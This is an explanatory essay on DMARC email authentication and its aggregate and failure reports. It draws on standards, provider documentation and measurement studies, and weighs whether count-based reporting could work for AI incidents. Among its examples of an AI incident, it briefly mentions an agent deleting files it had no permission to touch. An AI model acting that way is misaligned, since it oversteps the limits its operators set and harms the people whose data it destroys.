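# Reporting AI Incidents by Count: What DMARC's Aggregate Email Reports Can and Cannot Teach

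## How DMARC reports email failures, and why AI incidents raise a similar problem

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) is an email standard that lets the owner of a domain name, such as example.com, state how mail providers should treat messages that carry the name but fail authentication. It also lets the owner ask those providers for reports. The usual report is a table showing how many messages arrived in the owner's name that day, from which servers, and how many passed or failed. It contains no message text. Companies that run AI systems also hold evidence that outsiders need, much of it in private conversations. DMARC is a working example of sharing such evidence as counts, which raises the question of how much of its design would carry over to AI incidents.

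A forger who wants the passwords of a bank's customers can rent a server, write the bank's address in the "From" line and email people with accounts at Gmail, Yahoo and other providers. None of these messages pass through the bank's own computers, so the bank learns of them only when customers complain. The providers see every message, but they have trouble telling the forgeries from the bank's real mail, because the bank may also send mail through a marketing agency or from a branch office server that headquarters has forgotten. As a result, according to Kucherawy and Zwicky (2015) in *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, senders who had adopted authentication but received no feedback had difficulty judging how well it worked, and attempts to filter mail on authentication failures typically did not succeed.

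### SPF, DKIM and alignment

Forgery is easy because the basic email protocols do not check names. Any computer that hands a message to the mail system can put any domain name on it, as Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, explains. SPF is a partial remedy that deals with servers. The domain owner publishes a list of the machines that may send its mail, and publishes it in the DNS, the public directory that computers consult to look up domain names. Kitterman gives this example:

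`v=spf1 +mx a:colo.example.com/28 -all`

Under this record, mail for the domain may come from the servers that receive its mail (`+mx`) or from a block of sixteen addresses around one named host, and every other machine is unauthorized (`-all`). When a server connects to deliver a message, the provider looks up the record for the domain in the return address and checks whether it includes the server's IP address, its numerical address on the internet. The return address is part of the delivery instructions, like the one on an envelope, and may differ from the "From" line that the reader sees.

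DKIM checks the message itself. The sending system uses a private key to compute a cryptographic signature over some or all of the message, then adds the signature in a header line that also names the signing domain. The provider checks the signature against the public key in that domain's DNS entries. A valid signature shows that the signed parts have not changed since signing and that the named domain accepts some responsibility for the message. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) separates the signer's identity from the purported author's by design, so a valid signature may come from a domain unrelated to the "From" line.

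A forger can therefore pass both checks by using a domain they own, listing their server in its SPF record, and signing the message with a DKIM key for that domain. The checks pass for the forger's domain, not the one in the message's From address.

DMARC closes this gap by comparing the domain that passed SPF or DKIM with the domain in the "From" line, a check called alignment. Strict alignment requires the two to be identical, while relaxed alignment requires only that they belong to the same organisation, so mail.bank.example and news.bank.example match. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current core standard, states that nearly all domain owners find relaxed alignment sufficient. A message passes DMARC if either SPF or DKIM passes with an aligned domain.

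The owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail. With "none" the owner expresses no preference, with "quarantine" the owner marks such mail as suspicious, and with "reject" the owner declares every failure a clear sign of unauthorised use. The provider still decides what to do with the message. Herr and Levine forbid providers to reject a message solely because the policy is "reject", since legitimate mail fails too. A message that passes through a mailing list or an alumni forwarding address often arrives from a server that the author's domain never listed, or with changes that break the signature. Herr and Levine acknowledge that few providers make allowances for this and that their advice is unlikely to change this.

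A DMARC failure is a reason for suspicion but does not prove forgery. A pass shows only that the domain owner authorised the use of the domain, not that the sender is honest. DMARC does not cover forgers who register a lookalike domain or put a bank's name in the display field beside an unrelated address.

### One forged message, from sending to report

Suppose the bank owns bank.example and the forger owns bulk.example.

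1. The forger's server connects to a large mailbox provider and delivers a message. The return address is at bulk.example, and the "From" line reads alerts@bank.example.
2. The provider runs SPF and DKIM on bulk.example. Both pass.
3. The provider takes the domain from the "From" line and looks up `_dmarc.bank.example` in the DNS. There it finds the bank's record: `v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@bank.example`. The last part is the request for daily counts.
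4. The provider compares bulk.example with bank.example. They belong to different organisations, so nothing aligns and the message fails DMARC.
5. The provider weighs the bank's policy together with whatever else it knows about the server. If it knows nothing else, the standard requires it to treat the message as suspicious and not to refuse it outright.
6. The provider stores the result. After the reporting period, typically one day, it adds up the results for each sending address and emails the table to reports@bank.example.
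7. The bank's software reads the table. Among the rows for the bank's own servers is one for an address that nobody at the bank recognises, with 4,000 messages, all failed.

The bank now knows the size and date of the attack and the server it came from, which is enough to complain to the company hosting that server. It doesn't know what the messages asked its customers to do. It also can't be sure that the row is an attack, because the unfamiliar address may belong to the marketing agency. Herr and Levine suggest that finding such gaps in the owner's own authentication may be a more important use of the reports than identifying fraud. Owners usually start with the policy "none", read the counts, fix what they had overlooked, and then move to a stricter setting. This can take many months for a domain that sends mail infrequently.

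The table also leaves out attempts that the provider rejects before the DMARC check, so the more the provider blocks early, the less of the attack the bank sees. If the forger had also put bank.example in the return address, the provider might have refused the connection on the SPF result alone, before the "From" line arrived, and the attempt would not have been counted.

The daily table is an aggregate report, as specified by Brotman (2026) in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) Aggregate Reporting*. An owner can also request failure reports, which each describe a single failed message or a group of similar ones. Providers that send failure reports normally do so almost at once, and the reports may include the message's headers or its full text. These details would answer the bank's remaining questions, but the bank would also receive a stranger's email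 whenever a legitimate message failed by accident. Jones and Vesely (2026) write in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) Failure Reporting* that many large providers limit or disable failure reports and rely on aggregate reports. Herr and Levine write that most receivers refuse to send failure reports. Some providers send heavily redacted ones, which can be less useful.

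### From private arrangements to a standard

Before DMARC, a few large senders and mail providers had solved the bank's problem privately. Pairs of companies agreed on how the provider should treat the sender's unauthenticated mail and what it would report back. Kucherawy and Zwicky call these arrangements generally successful, but each one took manual coordination, so the approach could not work for the whole internet.

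This experience led to an industry group, DMARC.org. According to its *History* page, efforts began in 2010, the companies came together in the spring of 2011, and they published the first specification on 30 January 2012. The group brought together companies that received the mail (AOL, Comcast, Gmail, Hotmail, Netease and Yahoo) and companies whose names were being forged, including Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Fidelity and PayPal.

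The specification was published in March 2015 as RFC 7489, in the numbered series that holds the internet's technical standards. It had only "informational" status. It came from outside the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops those standards, and did not have the IETF's endorsement. The IETF did not publish its own version until 20 May 2026, when three documents replaced RFC 7489. RFC 9989 covers the core protocol, RFC 9990 covers aggregate reports, and RFC 9991 covers failure reports. The main changes include much more guidance on the risk that reports expose personal information, according to DMARC.org's announcement, *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026).

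A smaller change is relevant to any plan for many companies to handle the same number in the same way. The 2015 version let a domain owner ask providers to apply a policy to a chosen percentage of failing messages. Herr and Levine removed the option because providers usually applied percentages other than 0 and 100 inaccurately, and the errors varied widely between implementations.

### The same gap in AI

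An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, someone uses it to cause harm, or it acts outside its intended limits. Examples include a chatbot recommending a dangerous drug dose to a patient, a fraud ring using a model to write scam messages, and an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) deleting files it had no permission to touch. Legal definitions of an AI incident vary.

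Evidence of such events is mostly in conversations and in agent logs, which record the commands an agent ran and the files and websites it opened. The developer, which trains and supplies the model, and the operator, which runs a product built on it, hold these records. Regulators, researchers and other companies lack this evidence, as the bank did before DMARC. If the fraud ring spread its work over three companies' chatbots, with a few hundred requests to each, each company would see a small cluster of odd requests among millions of ordinary ones, and nobody would see the whole operation. If all three reported daily counts of suspected fraud by country, an outsider could add them up and might notice a rise in fraud.

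The obvious alternative to aggregate reporting is an individual incident report, which describes one case, with or without the user's words. A regime can require both. Aggregate-only reporting, in which the recipient gets counts but no account of any single case, raises a harder question. Large mail providers have moved a long way towards it in practice. A first search found no published proposal to apply DMARC's model to AI incidents, although one may exist, so the comparison must rely on evidence about its parts.

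That evidence bears on whether the report reveals the pattern, whether it protects the user, and whether the reporter has reason to be truthful.

DMARC reveals patterns well partly because its categories are mechanical. Two providers that receive the same message and look up the same records should reach the same verdict, apart from technical faults and differences in software, so their counts can be added together. Deciding whether a conversation amounts to attempted fraud takes judgement, and a popular chatbot has so many conversations that an automated classifier has to decide. Classifiers make mistakes, and two companies could report different totals for identical traffic. It is also less clear what to count as one incident, since a scam may take forty messages or a single one. Finally, the bank can compare each row of a DMARC report with what it knows about its own servers, but a regulator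 that receives a count of fraud flags has no similar record to check it against.

The DMARC documents differ slightly on how well aggregate reports protect users. Brotman writes that providers "should have no concerns in sending reports", because the tables contain no individuals' addresses and no content. Herr and Levine warn that for a small organisation even an aggregate report may reveal sensitive personal or business information. Their warning is the safer guide for AI, because a table showing one flagged conversation about self-harm, from a small company's internal assistant on one afternoon, may identify a person even though it contains no text.

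Email and AI differ most in whether the reporter has a reason to lie. A mail provider that counts forged messages is reporting someone else's wrongdoing to the owner of the forged domain. A high count doesn't embarrass the provider, and its own users benefit when the domain's owner tightens its policy. The provider therefore has little reason to lie, though it may not report at all. The standard doesn't require it to, and Herr and Levine name limited resources, policies against sharing data and privacy concerns as the common reasons for not reporting. An AI company would be counting failures and abuses of its own product, for readers who might fine it, sue it or take their business elsewhere. The company that searches hardest for misuse will also find the most, so counts alone will make it look worse than a competitor that barely searches.

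## What the DMARC standards put in each type of report

An aggregate report is an XML file, which puts each value between labelled tags. Brotman specifies every tag. The mail receiver usually compresses the file and emails it as an attachment. The file opens with the receiver's name and contact address, an identifier that helps the domain owner spot duplicate reports, and the start and end of the reporting period. The reporting day typically begins at midnight Universal Time, so reports from different receivers usually cover the same hours.

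The report next lists the policy that the receiver found in the owner's DNS record. If the owner changes the policy at noon, one report may mix results from both policies but list only one of them. Brotman leaves owners to watch for this, because making receivers track policy changes more closely would be a very large burden across the internet.

The rest of the file consists of records. A record covers all the messages from one server that had the same domains and the same results, so a server with some passing and some failing mail gets at least two. It contains:

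- the server's IP address and the number of messages;
- the action the receiver took under DMARC;
- whether SPF and DKIM passed with an aligned domain;
- a reason, if the message failed and the receiver departed from the owner's policy;
- the domain in the "From" line and, optionally, the domains of the return address and the recipient;
- the SPF and DKIM results before the alignment check, with the domain that each result applies to. A DKIM result also includes the selector, a label showing which of the domain's keys made the signature.

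The receiver picks the reason from a fixed list and may add a comment. The code "mailing_list" means that the message seems to have come through a mailing list, and "trusted_forwarder" means that it came through a forwarding service the receiver knows. The code "policy_test_mode" means that the owner had asked for a trial run. The other two codes are "local_policy", for the receiver's own exemptions, and "other". An owner can compare the codes across receivers, although "local_policy" could cover almost any decision.

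### A sample report for example.com

Suppose example.com publishes the policy "quarantine", and a large mail receiver sends it a report for 1 June with three records:

| Sending server | Messages | SPF and DKIM before alignment | DMARC result | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 192.0.2.10 | 12,000 | Both pass for example.com | Pass | None needed |
| 198.51.100.25 | 2,000 | Both pass, but for mailer.example | Fail | None, reason "local_policy" |
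| 203.0.113.77 | 4,000 | SPF fails for example.com, no DKIM signature | Fail | Quarantine |

In the file itself, the middle record looks like this:

```xml
<record>
  <row>
    <source_ip>198.51.100.25</source_ip>
    <count>2000</count>
    <policy_evaluated>
      <disposition>none</disposition>
      <dkim>fail</dkim>
      <spf>fail</spf>
      <reason><type>local_policy</type></reason>
    </policy_evaluated>
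  </row>
  <identifiers>
    <header_from>example.com</header_from>
    <envelope_from>bounce.mailer.example</envelope_from>
  </identifiers>
  <auth_results>
    <dkim>
      <domain>mailer.example</domain>
      <selector>k1</selector>
      <result>pass</result>
    </dkim>
    <spf>
      <domain>bounce.mailer.example</domain>
      <result>pass</result>
    </spf>
  </auth_results>
</record>
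```

DKIM appears as "fail" near the top and "pass" near the bottom because the signature was valid but belonged to mailer.example, not example.com. An owner who recognises mailer.example as the company that sends their newsletter can tell that the service signs with its own domain and needs a key for example.com. The receiver delivered the newsletters anyway, under an exemption of its own, but another receiver might not.

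The server at 192.0.2.10 is the owner's, and its mail passes. If the server at 203.0.113.77 were a mailing list that had relayed genuine mail from example.com and damaged it on the way, the record would probably include a broken example.com signature, since receivers must report the result of any signature they tried to verify. This record has no signature, which leaves a forger or a forgotten machine inside the company that never signed its mail. The owner can't tell which from the report. The format also has no field for the number of people who received the 4,000 messages.

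The owner also can't tell whether any of those people saw one, because the counts include messages that the receiver's other filters later blocked. A receiver could use one of the format's optional extensions to report whether mail went to the inbox or the spam folder, but Brotman strongly discourages this. Spammers own domains too, and they could use that information to study the filters. An AI company that published how many attempts each of its safeguards caught would run a similar risk.

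### What the passes and the server addresses add

If the receiver had sent only the total number of failures, the owner would have seen 6,000. The owner could not have told from that total whether there was a large attack on a correctly configured domain or the domain's own mail was badly misconfigured.

Because the reports count passes as well as failures, the owner can calculate failure rates. The 6,000 failures are a third of the 18,000 messages sent in the domain's name. Without the unknown server, the known senders account for 14,000 messages, of which 12,000, or 86%, passed. The other 14% is roughly the share of genuine mail the owner would put at risk by moving to "reject" today. Failure rates also help the owner interpret changes over time. If newsletter failures double in a month when the newsletter's readership has doubled, the old fault is still there but no new one has appeared.

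Because each server has its own records, the owner can work out a failure rate for each one. All 2,000 newsletters failed, so the service's set-up is wrong throughout. If only 40 had failed, the owner would look for an intermittent cause, such as a few readers forwarding their mail to another account.

The server's address also lets the owner combine reports. According to Google's *Set up DMARC*, large organisations may get hundreds or thousands of reports a day. If 203.0.113.77 appears in reports from six receivers, the owner can add the six counts and see one campaign. This works because an IP address identifies the same server in every receiver's reports, and usually doesn't identify a person. AI companies have no obvious equivalent. One company's account numbers are meaningless to another, and a customer's IP address may identify an individual.

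The arithmetic is reliable only if the reports are honest. Brotman warns that an attacker might send a domain owner large numbers of false reports to influence the owner's policy. The emails that carry reports must therefore pass DMARC. A pass confirms which domain authorised the report but not that its figures are right.

### Failure reports: the cause behind the count

The owner of example.com could use failure reports to answer its remaining questions. Jones and Vesely write that these reports are meant to let an owner find the cause of failures that appeared in the aggregate reports, and to alert the owner quickly to harmful mail sent in the domain's name. The owner requests them with a separate tag, `ruf`, in the DNS record.

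A failure report is an email in three parts. The first is a short notice for a human reader. The second is a block of fields for software, which must show whether SPF, DKIM or both failed to produce an aligned domain. The receiver adds the signing domain and selector for a DKIM failure, and the SPF record it consulted for an SPF failure. The third part is either the whole failed message or only its headers. Jones and Vesely ask receivers to include as much of the message as their privacy policies allow.

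With one such report on the 4,000 messages, example.com could quickly identify their source. A link to a fake login page would mean a forger sent them, while a batch of invoices from the Leeds office would mean they came from a forgotten server.

Jones and Vesely's sample report shows how headers can locate a fault. An author at consumer.example writes to a mailing list at forwarder.example, which passes the message on to a subscriber at gen.example, where it fails. The headers show that the author's signature was valid when the list's server checked it but did not verify at the subscriber's server. The list's own signatures, made moments earlier, did not verify there either. So the author's set-up is probably fine, and the fault probably arose after the message left the list's server, perhaps in the subscriber's own server. An aggregate report would also have included the failed signature,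 but not the earlier check that found it valid.

### Rate limits and grouping

If receivers send a report for every failed message, an attacker can flood a company with these reports by sending a million forged messages in its name to many receivers. Receivers must therefore limit how many failure reports they send.

Jones and Vesely go further and encourage receivers to combine similar failures into one report, which has a field for the number of incidents it covers. They write that the aim is "to report different failure conditions", not to count every failure. A receiver can hold reports for a while and merge those that match, or send only a set number per minute and discard the rest. Holding failure reports delays them, which makes them less useful against an attack in progress.

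Under this advice, the 6,000 failures at example.com might produce two reports. One would contain a newsletter, and the other a message from the unknown server with a note that it represented 4,000 messages. The owner would use the aggregate report to see how many messages failed and the two example messages to work out why. The number of failure reports would not show the size of the attack, because the receiver has merged or discarded most of them. The method also depends on the receiver judging which failures are alike, which is harder when a forger varies the text of each message.

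AI incidents could also be grouped, as a middle option between reporting only counts and reporting every case. A report would describe one example of each kind of failure and give the number of failures of that kind. This would expose far fewer conversations than reporting every case, though the people in the chosen examples would have no more privacy.

### Why large providers hold them back

Failure reports can reach someone who had no connection with the message. Todd Herr, who co-edited the current core standard, gave an example to the email industry blog Spam Resource in January 2024. A sends B a message that forges the domain of company C, which B has never dealt with. B's mail provider then sends C a failure report containing some of B's personal data. Herr at first thought the reports were ideal for troubleshooting and only later saw this problem.

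Failure reports also expose genuine mail that fails DMARC by accident. Jones and Vesely mention product launches, employee termination notices and calendar entries, and note that even a malformed calendar invitation can expose private communications. The blog's author, Al Iverson, had the impression from talking to DMARC vendors that failure reports are more likely to contain legitimate mail than forgeries. That is hearsay, but if it is right, most of the exposure falls on people who were not involved in any abuse.

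Failure reports can also expose the members of a mailing list. When someone posts to a list and the message fails DMARC on delivery to subscribers, the subscribers' email providers send failure reports to the owner of the poster's domain. An employer could learn this way who else belongs to a support group that an employee writes to. If someone forwards mail from one address to another, a failure report can also reveal the second address to a sender who knew only the first.

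Redaction is the standard's main remedy. In the specimen report, Jones and Vesely suggest replacing the author's name in "author@consumer.example" with the string "RT47aVey" wherever it occurs, and doing the same with the list's name. The domains stay readable, so the owner can still trace the route. But one of the headers contains the address to which the list delivered the message, x@gen.example. Neither replacement would remove it, so unless "x" is already a stand-in, the report would still identify a subscriber. Replacing addresses also leaves any name or diagnosis in the body of the message readable.

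A receiver can remove the body too, but that makes the report less useful to those who want it most. dmarcian, a company that processes DMARC reports, explains in *Where are the Forensic/Failure reports?* why a more private format has only been discussed. Security companies want less redaction because they need the data for their products, while domain owners can deploy DMARC without failure reports at all. dmarcian also says that receivers decline to send failure reports partly because of volume, since an attack by a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) could require a receiver to generate hundreds of thousands or even millions of them.

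Yahoo's handling of spam complaints suggests that who receives a report matters as much as what it contains. Yahoo's *FAQs* explain that when a user marks a message as spam, Yahoo can send a report with the full headers and original body. It does this only for a domain that has enrolled and whose DKIM signature is on the message, so the report normally goes to the organisation that sent the message, or a company acting for it, which learns that the user complained. A DMARC failure report goes to the owner of the domain in the "From" line when nobody has confirmed that the owner had anything to do with the message.

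### Who sends failure reports now

Google says Gmail does not support the `ruf` tag, so it sends no failure reports. Microsoft's *Set up DMARC to validate the From address domain for senders* states that Microsoft 365, its service for organisations, doesn't send them even when a domain owner requests them correctly. Both send aggregate reports, but Microsoft sends none for mail that an organisation routes through another company's filter first.

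Sources disagree about whether Yahoo sends failure reports. EasyDMARC's *Why are DMARC failure (forensic) reports not supported by major ISPs*, an undated page, reports that Yahoo has begun to send them and tells customers where to view them. PowerDMARC's *How to Read DMARC Reports*, which dates from May 2026 or later, lists Yahoo with Google and Microsoft among the providers that send none. Both companies' business is processing these reports, so both should know. Yahoo's own FAQs discuss DMARC without mentioning failure reports. PowerDMARC's page is probably more recent, but it may repeat what was true for years, while EasyDMARC's describes a specific change. Yahoo may send failure reports to only some domain owners, or may have stopped again, so owners can't count on receiving them.

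dmarcian names LinkedIn and the Chinese company NetEase as the main sources of failure reports. A list that the email company Postmark last updated in March 2025 includes both, along with hotmail.com and a number of very small sites. Microsoft's statement covers only Microsoft 365, so Hotmail, its consumer service, could be an exception, or the entry could be out of date. DMARCLY's *Which Domains Send DMARC Forensic (Failure) Reports?* adds the French and Czech mail providers laposte.net and seznam.cz and several banks, but it lists domains that have sent reports in the past and may no longer do so. The sample of attacks that a domain owner gets from failure reports therefore depends on where the forger's targets have their mailboxes, and it will be empty if the forger writes only to Gmail users.

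The IETF nearly dropped failure reports. In a 2022 message to its DMARC mailing list, Murray Kucherawy, an editor of the 2015 specification, suggested how to explain the decision if the group made it: "nobody used it and it's a PII [personally identifiable information] nightmare" (MSK, 2022). The working group closed in 2025 with the failure-reporting document unfinished, then had to reopen because the core standard depended on it. According to the IETF's notice of the reopening, *The Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc) WG*, there is "little evidence of uptake of this work in industry".

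According to the IETF minutes of the new group's July 2025 meeting, one participant described severe leaks, such as calendar invitations that revealed people's activities, and doubted that warnings in the document would help much. Another thought the reports useless but harmless. Mike Hammer objected that people getting something wrong is no reason to abandon it, and said he knew of people privately using the reports to deal with abuse. According to IETF's *Shepherd writeup*, the group held a consensus call on whether the document was worth publishing at all and decided to continue. The published standard recommends aggregate reports for routine use and advises those who enable failure reports to use them only for targeted diagnosis and for a limited time.

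Hammer's point deserves more weight than the low uptake suggests. A private arrangement between a provider and a known investigator limits who reads the messages and may provide evidence that is not in any table. However, the arrangement does not resolve Herr's objection, because B has still not agreed to share anything with C.

Some providers have meanwhile added more information about causes to their aggregate reports. In April 2021 Yahoo began to include DKIM selectors, which help an owner tell forwarded mail from mail sent directly, according to dmarcian's *Yahoo Begins Including DKIM Selectors in Reporting*. Brotman now requires the selector whenever a receiver reports a signature. Since August 2025 Google has used the "reason" field for an error code that shows which of its sender requirements a message failed, according to Palisade's *"Sender requirement failed" in Google DMARC reports*.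 Such a code could help example.com repair its newsletter without anyone disclosing a reader's mail. For the 4,000 messages from the unknown server, it would add little to the failed SPF check already in the table.

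## Measurements of DMARC reporting in use

A domain owner asks for reports in a public DNS record, so anyone can count the requests. Researchers put `_dmarc.` in front of each name on a long list of domains, look it up, and save the policy and report addresses. Repeating the scan shows which owners have changed their records. Scans don't show whether any report reached the address, whether anyone opened it, or whether it led to a repair. Most field evidence on DMARC reporting comes from such scans, so there is much better evidence about who asks for reports than about what they do with them.

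### Who asks for reports

The widest scan, which its researchers summarise in APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024), covered 280.3 million active domain names in 2023. It found DMARC records on 15.9 million of them, or 5.7%, although the article prints 5.4%. Ashiq, Li and colleagues repeatedly scanned .com, .net, .org and .se between January 2022 and January 2023 for *You've Got Report* (2023). Afnic, the registry for French domains, has published yearly figures for all of .fr, most recently in *SPF, DKIM, DMARC and BIMI on .fr* (2025). Länge, Ballreich and colleagues checked 100,000 of the most popular domains every day from April to December 2025 for *From Matrix to Metrics* (2026).

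| Domains scanned | Date | With a DMARC record | Records that request reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 280.3 million worldwide | 2023 | 5.7% | 43% |
| .com, .net, .org and .se domains with a mail server | January 2023 | 6.7% | 49% |
| All .fr domains | 2025 | 19.5% | 50% at most |
| 100,000 popular domains | April 2025 | 55.6% | 78% |

The .fr figure is an upper bound because 49.7% of the records there set the policy to "none" and give no address for aggregate reports. The owners of those domains are not asking receivers to act on mail that fails DMARC or to send reports.

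Domain popularity explains much of the spread. Within a list of the million most visited sites, Ashiq and colleagues found DMARC records on 45% of the top 10,000 domains and 14% of the bottom 10,000. Of those records, 87% in the top group and 63% in the bottom group included a request for reports. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of SPF, likewise found DMARC on 22.6% of the top million domains and 13.6% of all the domains it covered.

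These percentages count domains, and one company can control many of them. On 3 May 2022, the records of 1.3 million domains managed by dan.com disappeared. Because none of them had requested reports, their removal alone sharply raised the share of records with a report address.

Pressure from large mail providers has produced many new DMARC records, but these request reports less often than older ones. In 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring a DMARC record from anyone sending them 5,000 or more emails a day, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. All three recommend asking for reports, but none requires it. Of the 4,069 popular domains that Länge and colleagues saw adopt DMARC during their scans, about 40% began without a report address, compared with 22% of the records that already existed in April. They note that the only benefit of a record with the policy "none" and no report address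 is that it may satisfy the providers' rules. A law requiring AI companies to offer incident counts to anyone who asks could similarly create a channel that few people use.

### The companies that read the reports

Few people would want to read aggregate reports by hand, so companies now process them for domain owners. In the scan by Ashiq and colleagues, 70% of the records that requested reports sent them to an outside domain. Seven recipient domains accounted for 43% of this delegation. That figure comes from counting DNS records, although Ashiq and colleagues describe it as a share of reports. A large bank's record may bring in far more reports than a bakery's. Concentration was similar in the worldwide scan, where five companies held 30% of all report addresses.

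A processor with thousands of customers can see one server forging several of their domains, which no single customer could see from its own reports. The scans can't show how often processors compare reports across customers to catch forgers. One processor, dmarcian, also publishes a list of the mail receivers that send it the most reports, and Ashiq and colleagues used that list to choose which hosts to test.

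Some domain owners request reports but give an address where they cannot receive them. About 29,000 records in the worldwide scan contained a placeholder address copied from a set-up guide, such as "youremailaddress@yourdomain.com". The scan also found report addresses at 9,121 unregistered domain names, so a stranger could buy one and receive another organisation's reports. Of the 625 invalid records that Länge and colleagues examined, 324 had a fault in the report address or named a domain with no working mail server.

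A more common fault is that the recipient hasn't confirmed that it agrees to receive the reports. If example.com wants its reports to go to processor.example, the processor has to publish a short DNS record at `example.com._report._dmarc.processor.example`. Otherwise, anyone could direct a flood of reports at a stranger. Ashiq and colleagues found this confirmation missing for 520,000 of two million delegated records (26%), and for about 10% of such records even among the most popular domains. The domain owner usually can't fix this alone, because the recipient has to publish the record. UK Government Security advises owners who use a monitoring service to contact the service.

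Processing also costs money. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used to process aggregate reports for public bodies and others through a free service called Mail Check. It stopped on 24 March 2025, partly to limit cost and complexity, according to Lilley's *The Mail Check Deadline Has Passed* (2025). dmarcian says that 17,000 organisations were registered and that the NCSC encouraged them to find other tools. The NCSC then scheduled the whole service to close on 31 March 2026, according to Valimail's *Upcoming UK NCSC Mail Check changes and the best free alternative*. All three accounts come from companies that sell replacements, so their warnings about going without one deserve little weight, but the dates are easy to check. A regulator that collected daily counts from AI companies would also have to keep paying to process them.

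### An experiment on the senders

DNS records show little about the mail receivers that write the reports, so Ashiq and colleagues had to get receivers to send some. They bought two domains. They sent test messages from the first, running its mail server and DNS server themselves. They signed up the second with one email host at a time, which made that host the receiver. They changed the sending domain's DMARC record between tests to examine one behaviour at a time, such as whether the host would send reports to 50 addresses or to a domain that had never agreed to receive them.

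Ashiq and colleagues tested Google's hosting service, Gmail, Yahoo, Amazon, Fastmail and the Chinese services QQ and 163. None sent failure reports, and all seven sent reports on their own schedules instead of at the interval requested in the DMARC record. Google's hosting service, Gmail, Yahoo and QQ sent reports to outside domains without checking that those domains had consented, while Amazon, Fastmail and 163 checked. The researchers count six of the seven as departing from the standard's security recommendations, because they also include services that an attacker could trick into opening connections to a victim's server.

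The missing check allows an attack with one short email. The attacker lists 50 addresses at the victim's domain in their own DMARC record and then writes to a mailbox at Yahoo. Sending the email takes about 200 bytes. Yahoo sends a 4,626-byte report to each of the 50 addresses, so the victim receives roughly 1,150 times as much data as the attacker sent.

The study's best-known figure, an amplification of 1,460, depends on a second kind of report, which Google sends when it can't set up an encrypted connection to another mail server. The standard for these reports includes no check that recipients have agreed to receive them. The attacker has Google deliver a DMARC report to a server where the attacker has deliberately broken the encryption. Google then reports the fault to addresses the attacker has listed, which belong to the victim. Each fault report is 5,839 bytes and goes to 50 addresses,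 which produces this amplification.

Ashiq and colleagues call the likely attacks "annoying", mainly for small operators. They began warning all the hosts in January 2023, but only Google and Yahoo replied, and Yahoo dismissed the problem as non-critical. In a later dissertation, *Improving Internet Security through Empirical and Qualitative Studies of Email and DNS* (Khan, 2025), the lead researcher added Microsoft and Comcast to the results. Both checked for consent.

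In 2023 the two faults partly cancelled out. An owner whose processor had forgotten to publish its consent could still get reports from Google, because Google didn't check for it. Afnic wrote in 2025 that the coming version of the standard would make the check mandatory. This is safer, but it would cut off owners with incomplete set-ups, as well as anyone who has reports sent to a Gmail address, unless Google publishes its consent in the DNS. These owners would stop getting reports from some receivers and might assume that nothing was wrong.

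Operators don't always know how their own systems behave. Ashiq and colleagues also surveyed mail administrators in late 2022, and 26 of 63 said they sent DMARC reports. Of those 26, 18 answered detailed questions, and nine of the 18 didn't know whether their system checked outside recipients. The sample is small, and because it came from specialist mailing lists, administrators in general may know less.

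Aggregate reports are often malformed. Three of the researchers behind the worldwide scan collected more than 40,000 of them and found that 94.93% broke the syntax required by the 2015 standard (Hureau, Duda and Korczyński, 2024, *Stress Testing the DMARC Reporting System*). URIports found similar problems in millions of reports, and attributes some of the errors to ambiguous wording in the standard (*DMARC reports IETF RFC compliance*). URIports sells report processing, but the independent study supports its finding of widespread errors.

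In nearly ten years, a detailed public specification for counting mechanical events led to almost no fully compliant reports. A syntax error doesn't necessarily make a count wrong, though, and processors evidently can handle such errors. Both analyses also predate the format Brotman published in May 2026.

### Whether owners act on what they learn

Domain owners are usually advised to study reports before tightening their policy. The worldwide scan compared records from 2022 and 2023 and found that 70% of the domains that went from "none" to "reject" had no address for aggregate reports in 2022, which suggests that most of their owners did not follow this advice. Of the domains that had an address and moved from "none" to "quarantine", 37% dropped the address when they made the change. The researchers concluded that the reporting system "may be ineffective".

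The data don't fully support that conclusion. The scans were a year apart, so an owner could have added a report address after the first scan, read reports for six months and moved to "reject" before the second. Many domains never send mail, and their owners can reject everything without studying reports. A hosting company can also change thousands of records at once. The summary's figures are better for tightening in general, since 35.8% of the domains that adopted a stricter policy had no report address, so nearly two-thirds had one.

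The daily scans by Länge and colleagues avoid the timing problem, and their results look more favorable to reporting. Of the 2,160 popular domains that moved to full rejection with reports switched on, about three-quarters had already been requesting reports under a weaker policy. That count excludes domains that reached full rejection without a reporting address, but these were few, with the two most common routes accounting for 200 domains.

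In the same data, 19,625 domains combined a report address with a policy of "none" for the domain or its subdomains in April 2025. By December, 2,225 of them, or 11%, had moved to a stricter setting. Another 8,508 domains had an equally weak policy but no report address, and only about 4% of these appear to have become stricter, based on adding up the direct moves in the published tables. This rough comparison fits the idea that reports help owners tighten their policies, but doesn't prove it, because owners who care about forgery are more likely both to request reports and to tighten their policies.

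Even among owners who asked for reports, almost nine in ten kept the same policy for eight months. Afnic found the same pattern over a longer period. A .fr domain with the policy "none" in 2023 very probably still had it in 2025, and strict policies became more common mainly because owners new to DMARC chose one at once.

Some of these owners may have acted on their reports without changing their DMARC policy. For example, an owner might learn of a forgotten server from the reports and add it to the SPF record, but a scan of DMARC policies would count that domain as unchanged. Länge and colleagues also saw 80 domains go from "none" to a stricter policy and back again, possibly because genuine mail had gone missing. Finding out how many owners read their reports would require interviews or the processors' own logs.

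### Campaigns that reports might have exposed

There are few public accounts of forgery campaigns first discovered through aggregate reports. This is weak evidence that such discoveries are rare, because a company has little reason to announce that criminals have been using its name.

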